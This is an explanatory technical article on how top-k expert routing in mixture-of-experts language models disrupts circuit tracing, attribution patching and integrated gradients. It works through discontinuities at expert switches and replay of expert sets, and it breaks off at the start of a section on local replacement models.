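# Circuit tracing and attribution through top-k expert routing

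## Mixture-of-experts layers and circuit tracing

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token (a word or word fragment). Many or all of its layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them to run for each token. Most large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now have this design. The seven highest-placed open-weight models on the June 2026 Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by blind human comparison, are all MoE models (the leaderboard is reproduced in part in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token.

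Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding out how a network produces an output. A researcher takes one prompt, breaks the model's computation into interpretable pieces, and works out how much each piece contributed to later pieces and to the next token. Most of these methods rely on gradients or linear approximations, which assume that a small change inside the model has a small, proportionate effect. Top-k expert routing breaks that assumption because an expert either runs on a token or does not.

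### One transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of the prompt into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at one position receives a weighted mix of material from earlier positions. The feed-forward layer, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream. With $h_b$ for the residual stream at one position before block $b$, and $a_b$ and $f_b$ for the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward layer,

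$$h_{b+1} = h_b + a_b + f_b.$$

After the last block, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every layer only adds to the stream, we can ask how much each addition changed a given logit.

Normalisation complicates the sum because each part of a block works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream. RMSNorm, the common method, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026) point out in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that a large addition to the stream raises the divisor, which shrinks the stream's earlier contents in the next layer's input.

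Feed-forward layers in current models usually have the gated form $W_{\text{down}}(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x)$. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each project the input $x$ onto the hidden units, or neurons. The layer applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the $W_{\text{gate}}$ projection and multiplies the result by the $W_{\text{up}}$ projection entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ then maps the product back to the width of the residual stream.

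### Inside an MoE layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, each with its own three matrices. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that the sum above still holds, since the layer's output is still added to the residual stream. However, the layer computes $f_b$ differently.

The router is a small linear map that multiplies the layer's input $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, $s = W_r x$. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, which form the expert set $\mathcal{T}(x)$. It also converts the scores into gate weights, multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight, and sums the results. Many models add a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of which experts the router selects.

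For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the whole layer as

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} w_i\,E_i(x) + g_{\text{sh}}\,E_{\text{sh}}(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}(x)} p_j}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W_r x).$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $w_i$ is its gate weight, and $E_{\text{sh}}$ is the shared expert, which in this model has its own learned gate $g_{\text{sh}}$. The softmax gives all the experts probabilities that sum to 1. Renormalisation then divides the chosen experts' probabilities by their total, so that their gate weights also sum to 1.

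All 40 layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are MoE layers, and each routes every token to 8 of 256 experts. The routed experts hold 32.2 billion of the model's 35.9 billion parameters, and each token uses about 3 per cent of those 32.2 billion. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B A4B has 30 layers, each of which sends every token through 8 of 128 experts and one shared expert. Google DeepMind's model card lists 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones.

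The Qwen model's router spreads its probability over many experts. Chen and Yao found that, on Wikipedia text, the top expert receives 0.046 of the probability on average and the top eight together receive only 0.182, so renormalisation multiplies the chosen experts' probabilities by about 5.5. The next eight experts, which do not run, together receive another 0.080, so the router often leaves out experts that it scored almost as high as some it kept.

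### From scores to gate weights

Designs differ in how they turn scores into gate weights, which matters for tracing because it determines which scores a gate weight depends on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer and, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), applies the softmax after the selection, to the four chosen scores only. The Qwen recipe gives the same gate weights because its softmax over all experts divides every $e^{s_i}$ by one common sum, which renormalisation cancels. In both designs, a gate weight depends only on the scores of the chosen experts.

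*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), a study of why routers pick the experts they do, defines a standard layer with a softmax over all experts and no renormalisation. In such a layer, the scores of experts that don't run still affect the weights of those that do. Kim and colleagues also list sigmoid gates, which map each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. Without renormalisation, a sigmoid weight depends only on its own expert's score.

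A made-up layer with four experts and $k = 2$ shows how much the rules differ. Its router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, so the first two experts run.

| Rule | Scores that affect a gate weight | Weights of experts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all experts, then renormalise (Qwen3.6) | those of the chosen experts | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Softmax over the chosen experts only (gpt-oss-20b) | those of the chosen experts | 0.73 and 0.27 |
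| Softmax over all experts, no renormalisation | those of all experts | 0.57 and 0.21 |
| Sigmoid, no renormalisation | the expert's own | 0.88 and 0.73 |

A model depends on the renormalisation rule it was trained with. When Chen and Yao removed renormalisation from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, fell by 27.5 percentage points.

Gemma 4 computes its gate weights much as Qwen3.6 does, but its normalisation after routing is unusual. In *nemo_automodel.components.models.gemma4_moe.model*, NVIDIA's reimplementation for its training software, the router normalises and rescales the input, applies the linear map, takes the softmax, keeps the top $k$ weights and renormalises them. In Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4*, the layer applies RMSNorm separately to the weighted sum of the routed experts' outputs and to the shared expert's output,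 then adds the two results. The block can normalise this sum again before adding it to the residual stream.

If $m = \sum_i w_i E_i(x)$ is the routed mixture (leaving out a learned scale that Gemma gives each expert), the model passes on $m / \text{RMS}(m)$. Replacing one expert changes the divisor, and therefore the contributions of the seven others, even if their outputs and gate weights stay the same. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies both Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, includes the divisor in the gate weights by defining $\nu = \beta / \sqrt{\beta^\top K \beta + \varepsilon}$, where $\beta$ holds the ordinary gate weights, $K$ holds the inner products between the experts' scaled outputs (divided by the vector width), and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The effective weight $\nu_i$ of one expert then depends explicitly on the outputs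 of all the others in the set.

### Patching and attribution

Patching measures a component's influence directly. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one internal value with a value from another run, continues the computation, and records how the output changes. The replaced value can be a whole layer's output, a single neuron's activation or, in an MoE model, the output of one expert.

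Attribution predicts that effect, or assigns each component a share of the credit for the output, without making the change. In its simplest form, attribution patching, the prediction is the size of the intended change times a gradient. If $v$ is the original value, $v'$ the replacement and $F$ the quantity to explain, then

$$F(v') - F(v) \approx (v' - v)\cdot\nabla_v F.$$

Gradient-based attribution takes far less compute than patching. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs 8 routed experts in each of 40 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens involves 32,000 uses of an expert. Patching each of them separately would take 32,000 further runs, whereas one backward pass yields the gradients for all of them. Researchers therefore often use attribution to decide which patches are worth running. Xu and colleagues warn that if a component with a large true effect gets a small predicted one, nobody runs the patch that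 would have revealed it.

The quantity $F$ is usually a logit difference, the model's score for one next token minus its score for another. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it could be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Houston". The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally and so has no bearing on the choice between them. Writing $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ for the two logits and $I$ for an intervention, Xu and colleagues define

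$$F(I) = \ell_a(I) - \ell_b(I), \qquad \Delta(I) = F(I) - F(0),$$

where $F(0)$ is the value in the unaltered run. In their experiments token $a$ is the reference answer to a multiple-choice question and $b$ its strongest rival in the original run. They keep both tokens fixed through every intervention. If $b$ were instead whichever rival happened to lead after each edit, a change of leader would put a kink into $F$ that has nothing to do with the experts.

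### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A fine-grained account needs units smaller than experts, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to find features, which are learned directions or units that are active on few tokens and ideally each represent one concept.

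Two kinds of auxiliary network are common. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a vector of activations from a few active features. A transcoder learns to imitate a computation: it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, a contrast that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also draws. For a single layer the transcoder computes

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a,$$

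where $\phi$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature thus has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output when active. Training penalises both the gap between $\hat{y}$ and the true output and the amount of activity among the features.

Researchers disagree about how closely transcoder features correspond to parts of the original model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that roughly half of the feature activity in late layers comes from features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features varied between training runs and agreed poorly with the derivatives of the layer they imitate. This strengthens the case for tracing neurons directly, perhaps more so in MoE models, which have so many of them. A layer of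 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains 256 × 512 = 131,072 routed neurons, of which 4,096 run on a given token. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether single neurons pick out specific two-word phrases. Neurons in a dense model almost never did, while those in Gemma 4 26B A4B did for 20.1 per cent of the phrases. Transcoder features of the dense model did for 75.6 per cent, so neurons still pick out fine-grained concepts much less often than transcoder features do.

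An attribution graph shows how such units combine in one computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders to form a replacement model, and the graph describes how that model handles a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and error nodes, which represent the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge's weight is the source's activation times its linear effect on the target, and the weights of the edges entering a feature add up to that feature's input. This works only because the method freezes the remaining nonlinear parts, including attention patterns, at their values on the prompt. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. In a joint report from five research organisations,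 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph for the Dallas prompt on the small model Gemma-2 (2B), in which "Texas" features lead to features that promote "Austin", alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They treat such a graph as a hypothesis about the model that interventions must confirm.

### Smooth weights, sudden switches

The made-up layer with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 shows how top-k routing complicates circuit tracing. As long as the first two experts stay on top, a small change in the input changes the scores, gate weights and layer output only slightly. But the router margin between the second expert and the third, the chosen expert's score minus its rival's, is only 0.1. If the input changes gradually until the third score matches the second, the renormalised weights at the tie are 0.73 for the first expert and 0.27 for whichever of the other two is selected. The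 output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$ just before the tie and $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_3(x)$ just after, so it jumps by $0.27\,(E_3(x) - E_2(x))$ however slowly the input changes. Such a change in the expert set, between two runs or along a path between two inputs, is called an expert switch.

With eight active experts, swapping one for another causes a smaller jump in the layer's output. Chen and Yao's averages imply that the weakest selected expert in Qwen3.6 has a gate weight between 5 and 11 per cent. But the same flat distribution of gate weights leaves many unselected experts close to the cutoff, so small margins should be common.

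Chen and Yao also tested whether the choice of experts matters more than their weights. They kept eight experts running throughout and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Giving the chosen experts equal weights raised perplexity by 50 per cent on Wikipedia text, while sampling experts from the router's probabilities instead of taking the top eight raised it by 310 per cent. These figures exaggerate the effect of swapping a single expert near the cutoff, because they made both changes at every layer and token at once, and sampling can bring in experts ranked far below the top eight. Still, the model depends more on the choice of experts, which changes in discrete steps, than on their weights.

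A change in which experts one layer selects can also change the selections in later layers, because the altered output enters the residual stream from which later routers compute their scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Kim and colleagues found that cutting the number of experts per layer from eight to four or two made the choices in later layers drift increasingly far from those of the unaltered model. Patching a single expert is a much smaller edit, but its effects spread in the same way. Gradient-based tracing of an MoE model must either hold the original expert sets fixed, which leaves these changes out, or account for them in another way.

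## Why gradients miss a switch of experts

The gradient of an MoE layer exists at almost every input, and standard software computes it without raising an error. It describes how the layer responds as long as the same experts stay selected. When an intervention is large enough to bring in another expert, the gradient contains no information about what that expert will contribute.

### Smooth cells and the walls between them

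A router's scores are linear functions of the layer's input $x$, so the inputs that give two experts equal scores form a flat wall (a hyperplane) in the space of possible inputs. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses such walls to divide the space into cells, so that every input in a cell gets the same set of experts. At a wall between two cells, a running expert ties with an idle one.

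Inside a cell, the layer's output is a sum of gate weights times expert outputs, all of which vary smoothly with $x$. With renormalised softmax weights, a small change in the input changes the output by

$$df = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} w_i\,dE_i + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} E_i\,dw_i, \qquad dw_i = w_i\Big(ds_i - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} w_j\,ds_j\Big).$$

The first sum collects the changes in the running experts' outputs. The second collects the changes in their gate weights, which depend on how the scores $s_i$ move relative to one another. Neither sum includes an idle expert's output, so retraining an idle expert to produce entirely different outputs would leave the gradient at this input unchanged, even though it would change the effect of switching that expert on. The same holds for gates without renormalisation.

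*Router Drift Control* (2026), which analyzes reinforcement learning in MoE models, has the same restriction. Its derivative formulas treat the selected set of experts as fixed, as backpropagation ordinarily does, and hold only away from the boundaries where the selection changes.

### How large a jump is

Suppose the input moves towards a wall where the idle expert $j$ overtakes expert $i$, the lowest-scoring member of the set. At the wall, both have the same score $s$. The other $k-1$ running experts, which form the set $C$, stay in place. Whichever of the two tied experts runs, its gate weight is

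$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_{c \in C} e^{s_c}}.$$

Swapping $i$ for $j$ puts the same number $e^s$ into the denominator, so the weights of the experts in $C$ do not change at the switch either. Subtracting the output just before the switch from the output just after it leaves

$$f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}} = w\,\big(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\big).$$

The factor of 0.27 in the earlier made-up layer is this $w$. That layer has router scores of 2, 1 and 1 and keeps two experts, so $w = e/(e^2 + e) \approx 0.269$.

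Other gate rules lead to the same formula with a different $w$. For the same three scores, $w$ is 0.212 under a softmax over all three experts without renormalisation and 0.731 under a sigmoid gate. A layer that runs a single expert with a renormalised weight has $w = 1$, so a switch replaces the whole output of one expert with that of another. In Gemma 4, a switch also changes the divisor that normalises the routed mixture. If $m_-$ and $m_+$ are the mixtures just before and just after the switch, the layer's output jumps by $m_+/\text{RMS}(m_+) - m_-/\text{RMS}(m_-)$.

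The formula assumes that experts change places one at a time, and two results from Tran Huu and colleagues support this. They sort ties by how many experts meet at the cutoff, and call a tie between one running and one idle expert an order-1 discontinuity. Among inputs within a distance $R$ of the origin, the share that lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an order-$n$ tie shrinks in proportion to $(\epsilon/R)^n$, so ties of three or more experts are rare. They also prove that a random perturbation, modelled as Brownian motion, leaves its cell through an order-1 wall with probability one. If the perturbation's typical size in any one direction equals the distance to the nearest wall, the probability of at least one switch is at least 32 per cent by their bound. A patch moves the input in a particular direction rather than a random one, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often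 patches cause switches.

They also demonstrated a jump in a trained network, a four-layer image classifier whose MoE layers run 4 of 32 experts. They chose an input with a large gap at its nearest wall and compared the third layer's output on the two sides of the wall at smaller and smaller distances. The difference levelled off above zero. Because they picked the input for its large gap, the test confirms that trained models have jumps but gives little information about their usual size.

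### When a jump is small

The gate weight limits the jump. The expert that leaves is the weakest of the $k$ that ran, so under renormalisation its weight is at most $1/k$. With eight experts, that limit is 1/8, and Chen and Yao's figures for Qwen3.6 imply a typical weight below that.

A jump would also be small if the two tied experts produced similar outputs, but measurements suggest that they don't. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models built by merging the parameters of several specialised copies, which changes the experts a token gets. They compared the experts that a specialised copy and the merged model chose for the same layer input, across three model families (DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3-MoE) and two merging methods. Even the most similar pair of experts entering and leaving the selection had an average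 cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The whole mixtures, by contrast, had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98, partly because the two sets share some experts. To control for this, Wang and colleagues built random alternative sets with the same overlap and gate weights. The real alternatives were still more similar to the merged model's mixture than the random ones were, by 0.11 to 0.15. A router therefore tends to swap in experts whose combined effect resembles that of the experts they replace, even though the individual experts look unrelated.

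These cosines still allow sizeable jumps. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 differ by about a fifth of their length, and at 0.90 they differ by almost half. A single switch at a tie should usually change the output less than merging does, because merging can replace several experts at once. A jump in the layer's output also may not affect the logit difference. It has no first-order effect if it is perpendicular to the gradient of the logit difference, and Xu and colleagues note that the effects of a switch can cancel later in the model.

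The number of switches is a poor proxy for the size of their effect. Wang and colleagues tested whether the distance between two routings could predict the benefit of restoring a specialised copy's expert choices for a token. The distance separated tokens that gained from tokens that lost about as well as chance, scoring 0.47 to 0.52 where chance is 0.5.

### A switch that reverses the sign

A gradient can fail badly in a layer that runs one expert per token. Suppose the first expert contributes 2 to the logit difference when it runs, and the second would contribute −1. The router scores are 1.0 and 0.9, so the first expert runs and the logit difference is 2. An edit earlier in the model then raises the second expert's score from 0.9 to 1.2 and adds 0.5 to the contribution of whichever expert runs.

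After the edit, the second expert runs and the logit difference is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the true change is −2.5. The gradient includes only the first expert, whose output rises by 0.5. The router scores add nothing to it because the gate weight of a single renormalised expert is always 1 and so has a derivative of zero. The predicted change is therefore +0.5, which is too small in magnitude and has the wrong sign.

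Applying the edit gradually shows where the change that the gradient misses occurs. Let $t$ run from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full edit). The second expert's score is then $0.9 + 0.3t$, and the experts tie at $t = 1/3$.

| Point on the path | Second expert's score | Expert that runs | Logit difference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 0.9 | first | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| just before $t = 1/3$ | 1.0 | first | 2.17 | 0.5 |
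| just after $t = 1/3$ | 1.0 | second | −0.83 | 0.5 |
| $t = 1$ | 1.2 | second | −0.50 | 0.5 |

The slope is 0.5 everywhere on the path except at a single point, where the logit difference drops by 3. The gradient gives the exact effect of making the edit while replaying the original expert set, which is a rise of 0.5 in the logit difference.

### The integral and the jumps

Xu and colleagues state the general rule as a proposition. Let $f(t)$ be the logit difference along a path from the original run at $t = 0$ to the edited run at $t = 1$. Suppose that expert sets change at finitely many points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$ inside the path, and that $f$ is smooth with bounded derivatives between them. Then

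$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big],$$

where $f(\tau_j^-)$ and $f(\tau_j^+)$ are the values just before and just after a switch. The total change is the integral of the derivative plus the sum of the jumps. The proof integrates $f'$ over each smooth stretch, which gives the difference between the values at its two ends. Adding the jumps fills the gaps between stretches, and everything cancels except $f(1)$ and $f(0)$. In the example, the integral is 0.5, the only jump is −3, and they add up to −2.5.

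Each jump in $f$ is a change in the final output, so it includes all downstream effects of the switch. If a new expert in layer 10 alters the residual stream enough to change the expert set in layer 14, both changes occur at the same $t$ and belong to the same jump. Jumps can also offset each other, as when an expert leaves the set at one point and returns at another, producing two jumps in roughly opposite directions that may sum to nearly zero.

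The choice of path determines which switches count as jumps. To study the effect of forcing a layer to switch experts, Xu and colleagues run both the original and the edited expert set on the layer's current input and gradually blend from one output to the other. This makes the forced switch continuous, so the only jumps left on their path come from switches it triggers in other layers.

### First-order, second-order and multistep predictions

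If a patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the output score $M$ along the path between them is $f(t) = M(a + t\delta)$. Basic, first-order attribution patching predicts the change in $M$ using only the slope at the start of the path, $f'(0) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. This prediction is exact if $f$ is a straight line.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct it for curvature. They add the next term of the Taylor series,

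$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. A Hessian is too large to store for a model's activations, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one further backward pass. The correction captures curvature in the whole network after the patched component. That matters because Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and almost uncorrelated with it.

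A long patch can still take the activation beyond the region where one parabola fits. The multistep version therefore divides the path into $K$ equal steps, applies the second-order formula at the start of each and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{f'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{f''(j/K)}{2K^2}\right].$$

Each step's error is at most proportional to the cube of the step's length. With $K$ steps of length $1/K$, the total error is at most proportional to $K \times 1/K^3 = 1/K^2$, so doubling the number of steps should cut the bound to a quarter of its size.

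Zhang and Wang tested all three versions on models without expert routing. In GPT-2, the task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 18 per cent for the first-order prediction, 12 per cent for the second-order prediction and 3 per cent for the five-step version. In the small model Pythia-410M, the second-order prediction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while the five-step version reduced it to 18 per cent.

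The $1/K^2$ bound assumes that $M$ has a continuous second derivative along the whole patch. Zhang and Wang point out that the usual activation functions, softmax and normalisation layers meet this condition in normal operation. An expert switch violates it because $M$ itself is discontinuous there.

Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of steps $K$ grows, the prediction converges to the integral of $f'$ alone, so the sum of the jumps stays in the error. The first terms of the sum, $f'(j/K)/K$, are an ordinary numerical approximation of the integral and converge to it. The second terms together are at most $\max|f''|/(2K)$, which goes to zero. The jumps are missing because each sample records a slope on one side of a switch or the other, and no slope includes the difference in height between the two sides.

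Rerunning the router at every step doesn't help, and can make the prediction worse. If the edit in the example instead adds 0.5 to the first expert's output and 2 to the second's, the true change is −1, from 2 to 1. The slope is 0.5 before the switch at $t = 1/3$ and 2 after it, so the first-order prediction is 0.5. Recomputing which expert runs at each step gives a prediction of 1.4 with five steps and 1.475 with twenty. As the number of steps grows, the prediction approaches the integral of the slope, 1.5, and moves further from the true change. Xu and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 steps barely reduced the error in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which is why they estimate the effect of switches separately.

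Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score for deciding which first-order predictions need correction. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order prediction, and a score near 1 means curvature could overturn the estimate. In the original example the path has no curvature, so the score is 0 even though the prediction has the wrong sign. A researcher who uses this score on an MoE model therefore needs a separate check for expert switches, such as comparing which experts the original and edited runs use.

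### Softening the choice

Another option is to replace the hard choice with a gradual one and differentiate that. Tran Huu and colleagues propose a version that works with a trained router. Experts that would otherwise be idle also run if their scores are within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the cutoff, with weights that grow from zero as the scores approach it. This makes the output continuous. In their language-model experiment, which used this rule in both training and testing, perplexity fell from 35.5 to 34.4 with an average of half an extra expert per token. But the smoothed layer is a different function from the hard layer of a deployed model, and its gradient includes an otherwise idle expert only if that expert's score is already within $\epsilon$ of the cutoff.

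The same limit applies to a softmax over all experts with a low temperature $\tau$, the constant that divides the scores. As $\tau$ shrinks, the softmax approaches a hard choice. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) shows that with $K$ experts and a margin of $\Delta$ between the top two router scores, the losing experts' weights sum to at most $(K-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. The soft and hard routers therefore differ noticeably only where the margin is small compared with the temperature.

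In the top-1 example, the margin is 0.1 and the true change in the hard model is −2.5. If the layer used a softmax over both experts, the first-order prediction would be +0.28 at a temperature of 1, −1.27 at 0.1 and +0.50 at 0.01, and no temperature would bring it below about −1.5. A soft router can show that another expert is close to being selected and would move the output in the opposite direction, but the size of the predicted effect depends mostly on the temperature the researcher chose.

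### Integrated gradients and completeness

The decomposition has a direct consequence for integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing an output among the parts of an input. The method compares the real input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a vector of zeros, and follows the straight line between them. Component $i$ of the input gets

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

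The main attraction of integrated gradients is completeness, the property that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, the $\text{IG}_i$ sum to the integral of the slope of $F$ along the line from $x'$ to $x$, which equals the total change if $F$ is smooth. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes in its definitions that completeness depends on this smoothness. If expert sets change along the line, the attributions add up to the total change minus the sum of the jumps in $F$.

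Researchers met this problem before MoE language models became common. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed *Generalized Integrated Gradients* to explain lending decisions by systems that combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output is constant except for jumps. Their method uses ordinary integrated gradients on the continuous stretches of the path and assigns credit for the jumps separately. Assigning that credit is simple in a decision tree because each split tests a single variable. According to a later account of the method, *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), that variable gets the whole change in value when the path crosses its threshold.

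A router's decision has no single responsible variable, because a score depends on every entry of the layer's input and, through earlier layers, on every preceding token. One natural extension replaces the jump with a very steep ramp and applies integrated gradients to the ramp. With $m = s_j - s_i$ as the gap between the two competing scores, component $i$ of the input then gets the fraction

$$\frac{(x_i - x_i')\,\partial m/\partial x_i}{dm/d\alpha}$$

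of the jump, evaluated at the tie. The fractions add up to 1, though some can be negative. This restores completeness, but it requires finding every switch on the path and measuring the jump there, which in a deep MoE model can mean many extra runs.

### Replaying the expert sets in OLMoE

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, measured how far completeness fails in a real MoE model. The paper argues that an attribution means little unless its author specifies what the calculation holds fixed, and routing is one of its test cases. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. For 60 questions from the Natural Questions collection, Nguyen let the model write a short answer and applied integrated gradients to the logits of the tokens it produced. The baseline was a zero vector in place of the token embeddings, the vectors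 with which the model represents its input tokens. Nguyen approximated the integral by sampling the gradient at the end of each of $S$ equal steps, and calculated the unexplained share,

$$\frac{\big|\sum_i \text{IG}_i - (F(x) - F(x'))\big|}{\big|F(x) - F(x')\big|}.$$

Under natural routing, where every layer chose its experts afresh at each step, the median unexplained share was 56 per cent of the total at 20 steps, 121 per cent at 50 and 47 per cent at 200. The error of a numerical integral should shrink as the steps get finer, but this one more than doubled between 20 and 50 steps before it fell.

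Nguyen then repeated the calculation with a fixed expert set. The code recorded which experts each layer selected on the real input and used those at every step, while the gate weights could still vary. Engineers already use this technique for another purpose in reinforcement learning, where the software that generates text and the software that trains on it may round numbers differently. These small differences can change which experts are selected. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes such training software, a token goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation and to 2 and 8 during training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses this by replaying the recorded set and recomputing only the gate weights.

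With replayed sets, the unexplained share fell from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. At both step counts, it was about a third of the share with natural routing. This is good evidence that changes of expert cause much of the failure. The comparison doesn't measure the jumps precisely, because replaying the sets also changes the smooth part of the path. Experts that the router chose for the real input now process intermediate inputs that it would have sent elsewhere.

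Replay removes every switch, so in exact arithmetic the remaining error should vanish as the steps get finer. The error may have been shrinking toward zero, but more slowly than the simplest theory predicts. For a smooth function, the error of this kind of sum is roughly proportional to $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of steps, so four times as many steps should have cut the error from 37 per cent to about 9.

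The zero baseline is a likely reason for the slow decline. Zhang and Wang note that normalisation layers are smooth except near inputs with no variation, such as a zero vector. Under RMSNorm, scaling all the embeddings down by a factor of ten hardly changes what the first layer receives. The signal fades out only very close to zero, where a small constant dominates the divisor. Much of the model's response can therefore appear within a short stretch at the start of the path, and a sum whose first sample lies at $1/S$ can miss most of it. Until the steps are fine enough, this stretch affects the sum as a jump would. Nguyen also found a remaining error in a different kind of language model, Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens in an order that stays fixed along the path. Its unexplained share generally fell with more steps but stayed above zero.

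Rounding may add a little error. Nguyen ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.125. Rounding also affects the calculations inside each layer, and finer steps do not remove it.

The unexplained share also depends on how Nguyen computed the baseline output $F(x')$, which the paper does not specify. Attributions with replayed expert sets add up to the difference between the replayed model's outputs at the two ends of the path. If the baseline run used natural routing instead, any gap between the natural and replayed baseline outputs would remain at any number of steps. In OLMoE, such a gap can arise only if some tokens, such as the answer tokens written so far, kept their real embeddings in the baseline. The model's layers have no bias terms, so if every embedding is zero, every layer outputs zero whichever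 experts run, and the two baseline outputs agree.

The evidence that replay largely repairs completeness comes mainly from OLMoE. Nguyen's pilot runs on two other MoE models, Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, gave mixed results.

Incomplete attributions can still rank tokens usefully. Nguyen tested this by deletion, which removes the highest-ranked tokens first and records how the target token's score falls, and by insertion, which adds them back in the same order. The attribution rankings beat random rankings for 91 per cent of targets in the deletion test and 78 per cent in the insertion test. The unexplained share did little to predict which rankings would pass. A ranking needs only the order of the tokens to be roughly right, whereas completeness also needs the sizes of their attributions to be right. Attributions that miss half the total can still identify the tokens that matter, but they cannot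 support a claim that a token supplied 30 per cent of a logit. Beating a random ranking is also easy, since a method can do it by favouring names and content words over punctuation.

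## Building an attribution graph with the expert choice held fixed

Replaying the original expert sets removes the jumps that gradients miss, but every edge in an attribution graph must also represent a linear effect, so a researcher has to freeze or replace every nonlinear part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues showed how to do this for models with a single network in each feed-forward layer. An MoE layer adds another nonlinear part, the product of a gate weight and an expert's output. Researchers can treat that product in at least four ways, which differ in how much credit they give to the inputs that influenced the router.

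### The local replacement model

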